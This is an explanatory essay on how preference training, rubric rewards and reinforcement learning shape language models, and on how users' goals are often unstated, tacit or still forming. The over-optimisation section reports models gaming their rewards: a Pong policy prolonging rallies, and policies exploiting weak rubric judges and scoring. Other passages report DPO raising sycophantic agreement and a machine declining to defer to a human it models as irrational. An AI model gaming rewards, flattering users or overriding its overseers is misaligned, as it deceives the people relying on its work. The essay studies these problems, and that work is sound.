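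They tested this on a development model with 7 billion parameters, scoring it on a set of tests that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 70.3 |
| Instruction tuning, then more of it on the larger Qwen3 model's responses | 64.5 |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO with the larger model's responses as winners | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the preferred responses made it worse, but using the same responses in direct preference optimization (DPO), paired with rejected ones, made it better. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. DPO could still use them because its loss depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

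*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data for the Instruct version includes 125,000 pairs of this kind and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs, about 4% of the total, cover multi-turn conversations and are also synthetic. The paper also finds that DPO more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter model agreed sycophantically with users.

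Olmo 3 is trained with a preference-learning objective, but its preference data contain very little human preference. This is sensible if the aim is to make a model better at mathematics. But researchers originally collected comparisons because people can recognise things they cannot describe, and a label that records only which model wrote a response captures none of that recognition.

AI judges can reproduce some human judgements. When Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on two sets of summaries, it agreed with them 67% and 85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65% and 87%). GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did until the researchers told it to consider which summary was more concise. Pyatkin proposes sending some items to human annotators and others to AI.

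The last stage of training for Olmo 3 Think is reinforcement learning on about 105,000 requests. A program compares the model's answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones, runs tests on its code, and checks whether its responses meet all the explicit constraints in an instruction, such as a word limit. About a fifth of the requests are general chat, where no such program exists, so a language model scores the responses from 0 to 1, sometimes using a reference answer. The model being trained generates several responses to each request and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

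Some of the chat requests, including ambiguous ones, came from real conversations. For another part of the chat data, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the examples to make them clearer. This makes scoring more reliable, but it also removes some practice a model might get with unclear requests.

Preference learning and checkable answers contribute different things. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored as follows after each stage:

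| Test | Instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by an AI judge) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain in mathematics. DPO produced all of the gain in chat, but the final stage reversed part of it. The chat score reflects an AI judge's preferences, so it doesn't show that users were happier, but it suggests that preference data still matter most for responses that programs can't check.

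### Rubrics

Much useful work has no single correct answer but does have some requirements that people can state. For such tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria with a weight for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each request in medicine and science. An AI judge then checked each response against the items, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the response earned:

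reward = sum of weights of satisfied items / sum of all weights

A checkable answer is the special case of a rubric with one item, which asks whether the answer is correct.

They gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for the essay request might require the essay to describe a hard lesson (essential), use the first person (important), include a concrete scene (optional) and avoid clichés (a pitfall). The draft about a failed exam meets the first three but ends with a clichéd paragraph on resilience, so it earns 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. The judge's reasons are easy to inspect, an advantage over a reward model that outputs only a number. But if the user has a different episode in mind, nobody could write a rubric item for it from the request alone.

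Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, and this did better than adding up the weights. They tested several rewards on 1,000 requests from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations for which doctors wrote the rubrics:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a rating | 23.9% |
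| AI judge gives a rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric helps most when its writer knows what a good answer contains. An AI-written rubric made without a reference answer did hardly better than a plain rating from a judge that had one. In a separate test, a fixed list of general criteria for all requests did worse than rubrics written for each request. These results call for caution because HealthBench also scores responses by rubric, and in the main experiments the same AI model served as judge in both training and evaluation. The method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, where this is less of a concern, though the gain was smaller.

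Rubrics and checkable answers can also be combined. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

Models can learn to write the rubrics from human comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people compared pairs of research reports, and part of the model's reward depended on whether its rubric scored the preferred report higher. This is a promising way to use preferences, because people who can't say what makes a report good can still choose between two, and the model can learn criteria that fit their choices. The method helps an individual user with a tacit goal only if the comparisons reflect what that user would choose.

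### Over-optimisation

Reward models, AI judges and rubrics are imperfect measures of quality. If a policy trains on one for long enough, it may learn to produce responses that score well without being good. This over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, can happen even when the goal is complete and everyone agrees on it.

A reward model can miss part of a goal even when the goal is clear, as it is in Pong. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the game only on comparisons from the start of training, instead of collecting new ones as the policy improved. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models for language models tend to pick up on superficial features, such as a response's length and formatting.

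Developers can limit over-optimisation by penalising drift from the reference model, collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes, or stopping training early. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning and report that this did not cause over-optimisation. They did see over-optimisation when they trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, where the model's chat scores fell as it got better at following those instructions. Mixing in other kinds of task kept the chat scores high. The model trained on the mixture earned lower rewards in training than models trained separately on each kind of task, but it did as well or better in later tests, so the separately trained models had probably earned some of their extra reward by exploiting the scoring.

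Rubrics do not fully solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific tasks with AI judges of different strengths. With weak judges, rewards rose substantially during training, but stronger judges did not confirm the gains. For example, the weak judges gave credit when a response met only part of a multi-part criterion or implied something it should have stated.

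Stronger judges made such mistakes much less often, but they did not help when the rubric left out an important way a response could fail. In that case, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. For a medical question, an expert who notices such an omission can add the missing criterion.

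## Five ways a user's goal can be incomplete

An expert can add a missing criterion to a medical rubric because someone knows what a good answer to a medical question contains. It is less clear who could supply the missing criterion for the user who disliked a competent draft of "a personal essay about a hard lesson", because that depends on how the user's goal was incomplete.

### Five questions about what is missing

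An unstated goal is one that the user knows but has not mentioned. The essay writer may want 600 words about their brother's addiction but type only a short request, because typing is tedious or the rest seems obvious. The goal was unstated if the user, when asked, can answer straight away and would have given the same answer an hour earlier.

A goal is tacit if the user can't describe it but can reliably recognise what meets it. For example, a writer who is asked what voice an essay should have says "more like me", which is true but doesn't help. The same writer quickly picks one of ten opening paragraphs, and picks it again the next day when the ten are in a different order.

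An unknown requirement is something the task requires that the user is unaware of or mistaken about. Suppose the writing course rejects essays over 500 words, and the applicant has not read the rules. If the assistant asks about length, the applicant will give the wrong answer, and if it writes 600 words, the applicant will approve them. A requirement is of this kind when the right answer depends on facts outside the user. Here, someone who had never met the applicant could find the limit on the course's website.

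An unformed goal is one that the user had not settled before the exchange began. The writer may be sure that their brother's illness taught them something without having worked out what. A question might prompt them to decide, but they had no answer to report before it was asked.

A user's goal is changing when they want one thing now and another later. On Monday the writer wants an essay for the application, but by Wednesday they have reread it and want to send it to their brother as a letter. They could have said clearly what they wanted on either day, so the test is whether their answer stays the same over time. A user who always wanted 500 words but typed 5,000 is changing only the request when they correct it.

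| | Could the user answer a direct question? | Would they recognise the right result? | Does the answer lie in the world? | Did it exist before the exchange? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated goal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| Tacit goal | Only vaguely | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| Unknown requirement | No, or wrongly | Not until the consequences show | Yes | Yes | As long as the facts do |
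| Unformed goal | No | Not reliably | No | No | Perhaps, once formed |
| Changing goal | Yes, at any one time | Yes, by the current goal | No | Yes | No |

Some of these questions are much easier to settle than others. An assistant can test the first two in conversation and investigate the third, while the fifth takes time to settle. The hardest is whether the user had an answer beforehand, because it concerns a past state of mind that may have left no evidence.

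*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) classifies intent differently, by whether the user reveals it bit by bit, revises it, or redirects it during a conversation. An experimenter can apply these categories to a transcript, but a user who reveals a requirement on the third turn may have known it all along or may have just thought of it. Jo and colleagues find a similar split between research fields. Machine-learning research tends to treat intent as hidden but stable, so that the right questions will recover it, while research on human-computer interaction treats it as something people construct through reflection and comparison. The machine-learning assumption fits unstated goals well but unformed goals poorly.

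### The essay and a payment module

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the coding example. Checkout in an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response got lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

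The lost responses are an unknown requirement in the making, because they mean that the module must check for an earlier charge. The same request could be incomplete in other ways too. Apart from the lost responses, the entries in this table are invented:

| | Personal essay | Payment module |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated goal | The essay is about the user's brother | The owner wants at most three attempts |
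| Tacit goal | A voice that sounds like the user | An error message that suits the shop's customers |
| Unknown requirement | The course's 500-word limit | The module must not repeat a payment that went through |
| Unformed goal | What the lesson was | What happens to the order if every attempt fails |
| Changing goal | The application becomes a letter | The owner decides to move to another payment company |

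Each kind describes one gap in a goal, so a single request can contain all five. Some gaps also belong to two kinds. If the agent asked whether customers may pay twice for one order, the owner would immediately say no, which makes the requirement look like an unstated goal. But the owner doesn't know that retrying puts this goal at risk. Asking the owner directly works only if someone already knows enough to ask the question.

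Jo and colleagues describe a user who asks for advice on being more productive and doesn't realise that they are burnt out. The researchers treat this as tacit knowledge, since the user would find their state hard to put into words. It also resembles an unknown requirement, because a doctor might notice the burnout first. When the relevant fact is the user's own condition, it can be both "in the world" and "in the user".

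The essay request comes from *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where the user is a harder case. The user dislikes a neutral, formal draft and asks for "maybe a unique tone", but cannot answer when the assistant asks which tone. An emotional draft feels like too much, and a toned-down revision feels too distant. After several more turns, the user realises they want a narrative that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. The goal was tacit if the user had this standard from the start, and unformed if they arrived at it by reading drafts.

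### Evidence that goals are often not there to be read off

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on gambling. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a study in which 173 students considered pairs of bets. Each pair set a safe bet against a long shot with nearly the same expected value, the average amount a bet would pay over many plays. One pair was:

| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
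|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 with probability 0.99 | $1 with probability 0.01 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 with probability 0.33 | $2 with probability 0.67 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency was uncommon, and 144 students never showed it.

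These students had no money at stake. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics and ran their own version with real payoffs. People who chose the safe bet then priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without payoffs and 70% of the time with them.

Slovic's explanation is that people have no stored value for such a bet, so they work one out when asked, and the form of the question affects how. People asked for a price focus on the dollar amounts, starting from the $16 and adjusting down too little. A choice draws more attention to the odds. In his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, he argued that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

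People are also poor at explaining their preferences. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. This is weaker evidence about goals than it may seem, because the shoppers were wrong about the cause of their choice, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their own evaluations and plans. The finding applies most directly to feedback. A user may dislike a draft but give a reason that wouldn't help the assistant improve it.

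The classic source on tacit goals is the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi added that the police had found a way to draw out this knowledge by letting witnesses choose noses, mouths and other features from a collection of pictures. The witness knew the face before seeing any pictures, unlike in the case of the bets, where on Slovic's account there was no value to find.

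Studies of writing and design come closer to what people do with assistants. Linda Flower and John Hayes asked writers to think aloud as they composed, and reported in 1981 that the writers built up networks of goals as they went, sometimes replacing a main goal because of what they had learned by writing. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön described design as a kind of conversation with the material, in which a designer draws something, sees unintended consequences, and revises their idea of the problem. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross (2001) studied nine experienced industrial designers, each designing a litter system for Dutch trains. Several thought of keeping newspapers separate from the other rubbish and reorganised the task around that idea. Dorst and Cross concluded that the problem and the solution develop together.

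Studies of language-model users support this. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises research in which non-experts wrote prompts opportunistically and struggled to say precisely what they wanted. It also describes the argument that goals emerge through interaction.

These findings don't show that people usually lack goals, because researchers deliberately chose bets that were unfamiliar and closely matched, and design tasks that were open-ended. Someone who wants a letter translated into French by noon has a goal and probably stated it in the prompt.

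### Could these be stable preferences, badly measured?

A preference reversal shows that two questions produced conflicting answers. It doesn't prove that the students had no stable preference between the bets. They may have had a stable ranking and been bad at setting prices.

This objection has decent support. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced about two-thirds of the reversals they studied to people overpricing the long-shot bet, and only about a tenth to circular preferences. That fits the view that people's choices were roughly right and their prices were wrong. In the same year, Chu and Chu reported that reversals faded quickly when an experimenter took people's money by trading against their inconsistent answers. Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice and incentives, so their early answers are poor first attempts.

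One reply is that careless mistakes should run in both directions, whereas the reversals ran mostly in one. This rules out random error, but the method could still be measuring a real preference with a consistent bias, like a thermometer that always reads too high. A better reply is that people can become consistent without finding out what they wanted. People who lose money by contradicting themselves have a reason to settle on some ranking, and any consistent ranking will protect them.

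Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec supported this reply with an experiment in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a less expensive trackball. The arbitrary number influenced how much students bid, but their bids were still orderly. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects in similar experiments in 2012, so the size of the influence is in doubt.

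The objection is probably right about some preferences and wrong about others. The students seem to have known that they valued the keyboard more than the trackball, but not what either was worth to them in dollars. Similarly, an essay writer could be certain that the essay must not embarrass their brother but have no view about its tone. Better measurement would help identify the writer's preference about their brother, but it would find no preference about tone.

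### Discovery and construction

A user discovers a goal if the exchange uncovers a preference they already had, and constructs it if the preference forms during the exchange. An assistant can be right or wrong about a preference that already exists. But if its drafts help create the preference, they also help set the standard by which the user will judge them, so the user's satisfaction at the end is weaker evidence that the assistant did well.

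A preference the user cannot name and one they have not yet formed usually look the same from outside. Kim and colleagues describe an essay writer who could not name a tone but recognised what they wanted after reading several drafts. The transcript would be the same whether the writer had always admired restrained writing without having a word for it, or had no view until an overwrought draft followed by a cold one made the middle attractive.

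Kim and colleagues built a simulated user, a language model with a hidden tree of preferences that it cannot mention until the assistant brings them up. The setup models discovery, since the assistant can only bring out preferences already in the tree. But they point out that such a user will appear to construct its goals from whatever the assistant mentions. They also acknowledge that real users may start with no direction at all, which would give the assistant more influence over the goals that form.

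An experiment could suggest whether people discover a preference or form it as they see drafts. Suppose 200 people want an essay, and half see a plain draft first while the other half see a lyrical one, with the same further drafts available to everyone. If 70% of both groups end up with a plain essay, the order made no difference, and discovery looks more likely. If 80% of those who saw the plain draft first end up with a plain essay, but only 40% of the others do, the first draft influenced what people ended up wanting. Even that result would not be conclusive, because someone with a fixed but hidden preference might stop at the first draft that was good enough. The experiment also compares groups, so it can't show which happened to a particular writer, who can't repeat the exchange with no memory of the first time.

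Asking the writer doesn't settle the matter, since the shoppers in the stockings study were sincere but wrong about their reasons. Waiting to see whether the preference lasts doesn't settle it either, because people can stick to a preference that began arbitrarily.

Real interactions show the same ambiguity. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a chat interface that tracks a user's goals and explains how the model has interpreted each one. In a user study, these explanations often encouraged people to reconsider or revise their goals. Some participants may have come to see their own aims more clearly, while others may have adopted the model's version because it was on the screen and well phrased.

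### How common incomplete goals are

The best figure for coding agents comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with agents such as Claude Code and agreed to share the logs. Liu and colleagues had people read 100 randomly chosen sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56% of these sessions, the first instruction omitted important requirements that later proved necessary. These concerned the scope of the task, or how the agent should implement, check or deliver the work.

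With only 100 sessions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The developers were also early adopters working in public. The annotators knew how each session had turned out, which makes it easier to see a later request as something the task had needed from the start. But even a figure well below 56% would mean that incomplete first instructions are common in this kind of work.

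The figure does not show why the requirements were missing. A developer who asks for tests on the ninth turn may have wanted them from the start, only just decided on them, or learned from an error that they were necessary. Liu and colleagues also judged whether the agent could have inferred each useful later requirement before the user stated it, and found that it could have in 52% of cases. Their abstract describes these requirements as inferable "from the project", but the annotators considered everything in the session up to that point, including errors and results from the agent's own work, so fewer than 52% may have been inferable when the user typed the first instruction. The 52% is also not a count of requirements unknown to the user, because a user may already know a requirement that the agent could infer.

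A similar pattern appears, in a much narrower sample, with research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and selected those in which the person reworded their question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases (87%), the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Because of that selection, the figure is weak evidence of how often questions are incomplete in general, but the cases are more useful for showing what people leave out. Of the 176 first questions, 45% lacked limits of scope such as a period or population, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, with some overlap. Someone who omits a date range probably knows it, but someone who omits a technical term may have learned it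 only from the agent's first report.

These studies give no directly comparable figure for chat, because the chat studies judged requests by their wording and did not follow conversations to see what turned out to be missing. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) had a language model classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats. It marked more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that they lacked an important fact and a high-quality answer would be difficult without it. One example asked for places to park near 72nd Street. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites this study when it says that chat logs have confirmed that underspecified instructions are prevalent.

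In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 requests from five collections used to test language models, mostly from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o labelled 18% of them as lacking essential information and 76% as open-ended. Three models also judged whether each request needed more context, and agreed that 1,881 (53%) did. The share of requests that count as incomplete therefore depends heavily on the definition. For example, one answer to a question about how antibiotics work could serve almost anyone, but the best answer depends on how much biology the reader knows.

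A cautious reading is that about a fifth of chat requests in these collections lacked something essential and around half would have benefited from more context. Language models supplied all the labels, and some requests came from people testing a chatbot. A classifier that reads only the request will also miss some gaps. For example, it would be unlikely to detect that the essay writer had not decided what the lesson was, or that the writing course had a word limit.

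Goals that change outright seem to be less common, at least in coding. Baumann and colleagues had a language model assign each SWE-chat session to a type of user. The most common was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent's work in detail but keeps the same goal. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the others. Together with the 56%, this suggests that most later requirements fill in a goal without replacing it. But each session received only one label, so a nitpicker who changed one decision would not be counted as a mind changer.

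A user's prompts can depart from their stated intention without their goal having changed. In the controlled study *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), users specified what they intended to do, and the researchers checked whether their prompts matched. In 27% to 38% of conversations, depending on the experimental group, more than half of the prompts departed from that intention, usually starting with the second prompt. Many of the departures were questions about the programming language, perhaps because people needed to understand the code they had just received. A developer who asks what a line does may still want the same program.

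## What preference training assumes about the user

Incomplete requests are common, and developers train assistants on people's choices between responses to them. Several research groups argue that this training mishandles incomplete goals in ways that more data would not fix. They object to three assumptions behind it: that people can rank any two responses, that the request contains everything the ranking depends on, and that people can judge a response without seeing what it leads to.

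### Ranking every pair

Suppose the essay writer has a plain draft and a lyrical draft and can't choose between them. The assistant then fixes a clumsy sentence in the plain draft. The writer prefers the improved plain draft to the original but still can't choose between it and the lyrical one.

These three judgements are reasonable, but no single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them all. If the writer picks the plain and lyrical drafts equally often, those two need equal scores, and the same is true of the improved plain draft and the lyrical draft. Both plain drafts then have the same score, so the model predicts that the writer will choose the clumsy original over the improved version half the time.

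If the writer in fact chooses the improved version over the original 90% of the time, and each pair comes up equally often, the closest fit is this:

| Comparison | Writer picks the first | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Improved plain or original plain | 90% | 76% |
| Improved plain or lyrical | 50% | 64% |
| Original plain or lyrical | 50% | 36% |

The model understates the writer's one clear preference and adds two that the writer doesn't have.

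Philosophers call this pattern the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version about preferences to the 1950s and gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, yet it doesn't seem to be. Raz concludes that the careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better, nor are they equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a system that gives every option a single score cannot represent this relation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same objection to reward and utility functions in general.

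Some philosophers reply that one career is better but we don't know which, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Ruth Chang thinks such options are comparable through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". A labeller would make the same choices whichever view is right, so they would be just as hard for the reward model to fit. The views do differ on what an assistant should do next. More information would help a writer who doesn't know which draft is better, but it may not help one who values both plainness and lyricism and has no settled way to trade them off.

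Labellers often have to choose between options they cannot compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that these people will look irrational to a system learning from their choices, because they may reverse a choice when they see the same pair again. In the formal setting they study, a machine decides whether to act or to defer to a human. If it has high confidence in its estimate of what the human wants and models the human as irrational, it has less reason to defer, and could make a decision for someone because they found it hard.

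Developers have some good replies, the simplest being that Bradley-Terry already allows for noise, and that a torn labeller who picks at random is just noisy. This works for any one pair, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the three.

Another reply is to let labellers declare a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a model from 1967 to reward learning, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts the same model to DPO. It adds a threshold α to the usual formula:

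P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie, and setting α to zero gives ordinary Bradley-Terry. This model can fit all three judgements. If α is 1, for example, the original plain draft can score 0, the lyrical draft 0.7 and the improved plain draft 1.4, so that only the two plain drafts are more than 1 apart.

But the assistant could improve the lyrical draft too, and the writer could remain torn between that version and the original plain draft. Each improved draft must now score more than 1 above its own original, so those two gaps add up to more than 2. Each must also score at most 1 above the other original, so those two gaps add up to at most 2. Both sums equal the total score of the improved drafts minus the total score of the originals, so no set of scores can fit the writer's preferences. Allowing ties accounts for drafts that are nearly equal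 in quality, but not for drafts that are good in different ways. The DPO version also trains the policy to bring the implied scores of tied responses together, as if the labeller had called them equal.

Labellers could also abstain, as Christiano and colleagues allowed. This keeps arbitrary choices out of the data, but the reward model still scores both drafts. If the scores happen to differ by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring draft's probability to the other's by about 150.

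Wang suggests using several reward models that weight the user's aims slightly differently, and counting a preference only when all of them give the same ranking. Suppose the plain draft scores 5 for restraint and 3 for vividness, and the lyrical draft scores the reverse. A model that gives restraint 60% of the weight scores the plain draft higher, by 4.2 to 3.8, and one that gives vividness 60% scores the lyrical draft higher by the same margin. Raising the plain draft's restraint to 5.2 changes neither ranking, but both models score the improved plain draft above the original. These rankings fit all the judgements, including those about an improved lyrical draft. When the models' rankings differ, an assistant could show the user both drafts. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang has not tested it.

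He also doubts that developers could tell from labels which choices were hard. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over, and the choice looks the same in all three cases. Adding an "incommensurable" button would require people to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, which most have never had to do. That standard seems too demanding if the aim is only to discard unreliable comparisons, since a button for "I can't compare these" would be enough.

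The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that often works well. That is probably fair for most chat requests, where a torn labeller would be content with either response. The approximation is more worrying when the user hasn't decided something that matters to them, such as whether an essay should name the writer's brother. The reward model may score one answer slightly higher for no good reason, and the policy may then give that answer almost every time.

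### Information missing from the request

The three-draft problem can arise with a single person, but comparisons usually come from many people, and the reward model isn't given their reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It could be who the person is, what they want the response for, or which instructions they received as a labeller.

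Take the essay request again. Suppose 55% of the people who type it want a writing exercise, and 45% want an essay for a course application. One response is a finished essay about an invented exam, which is fine as an exercise but useless in an honest application. Another is a template with gaps for the user's own experience. With invented values:

| Response | Exercise (55%) | Application (45%) | Average value |
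|---|---|---|---|
| Invented essay | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Template | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The template is much better on average. But if labellers divide in the same proportions and each picks the response they prefer, the invented essay wins 55% of comparisons. Its Bradley-Terry score is then higher than the template's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy would give the invented essay 88% of the time.

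The comparisons record which response each person preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly. Preference learning would train the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it does more good overall.

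They also prove more generally that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts, given unlimited comparisons, with every pair sampled equally often and the scores free to take any value. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. This ranking arises because, when the loss is at its minimum, each response's total predicted wins must equal its total observed wins. Predicted wins rise with a response's score, so a response with more observed wins must have a higher score.

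With only two responses, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote. With more, the result can depend on which other responses are in the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates this problem for RLHF. Suppose labellers also compare both responses with a list of application tips, which is worth nothing to people who want an exercise and 0.5 to applicants. The invented essay beats the tips 55% of the time, so its average win rate stays at 55%. The template beats the tips every time and still beats the essay 45% of the time, so its average is 72.5%. The template now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about either response.

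*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head, as a known failure of Borda. The invented essay is a Condorcet winner because it beats both the template and the tips, but passing it over is better for users in this case, so this property of Borda is not always a drawback. Developers should worry instead that the ranking depends on which responses happened to be in the data.

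A better algorithm could not, in general, recover the average value from the same comparisons. Suppose the template were worth only 0.1 to everyone. People who wanted an exercise would still prefer the invented essay, and applicants would still prefer the template, so the comparisons would again divide 55 to 45. But the invented essay would now be much better on average. Since the choices are the same in both cases but the better response is different, no method could get both right from the choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons fails in some case like this, even with unlimited data.

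A more encouraging theorem in the same paper shows that, under mild conditions, preference learning ranks responses by their average value if hidden context makes the value of every response vary in the same way, independently of the others. This assumption may be a reasonable approximation when labellers differ mainly through carelessness or small differences in taste. It fits incomplete requests poorly, because the value of a response that commits to one reading varies far more from user to user than the value of one that allows for several.

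Another reply is that developers could ask labellers to judge on behalf of everyone who might send the request, rather than vote for what they personally like. The labellers would then all pick the template. This is a good reply and easy to try, but it requires labellers to notice that the request has a second reading, and a request for a personal essay looks perfectly clear. Pyatkin also counts underspecification among the things to examine when labellers disagree.

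Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be good. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count gives less weight to extreme values than an average does. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it protects everyone else from a small group with extreme preferences.

Their own remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which labellers had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model didn't know which standard applied to which pair, so the standard was the hidden context. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful output:

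| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the bottom of its predicted range helped, though predicting a range did not help by itself. This method penalises responses that are very good by one standard and very bad by another, so it might favour the template over the invented essay. But the ranges come from the same kind of comparisons, so they can't fully show how strongly people feel, and they don't show which kind of user is asking.

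Pairwise comparisons also reveal little about what kinds of user there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that different types of labeller cannot be identified from pairwise choices, only from rankings of at least three responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked more than two responses at a time, but the training loss split those rankings into pairs.

Results about elections apply only roughly to language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of related responses and changes as developers collect data. A real reward model is trained on very few of the possible comparisons and has to generalise from them, so it may rank a response higher or lower than the Borda count would.

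If information about the user's goal is available, the most direct solution is to include it in the input to both the reward model and the policy. When that input shows that a user is applying for a course, the invented essay loses every comparison among applicants. This works for an unstated goal that the user can supply or that the assistant can find in earlier conversations. Otherwise, the assistant has to ask.

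### Judging one response at a time

Asking only pays off later in the conversation. Herlihy and colleagues express the problem by comparing two objectives. Let U be how useful something is to a person with a particular goal. In simplified form:

ideal policy: maximise the average of U(goal, whole conversation) over users

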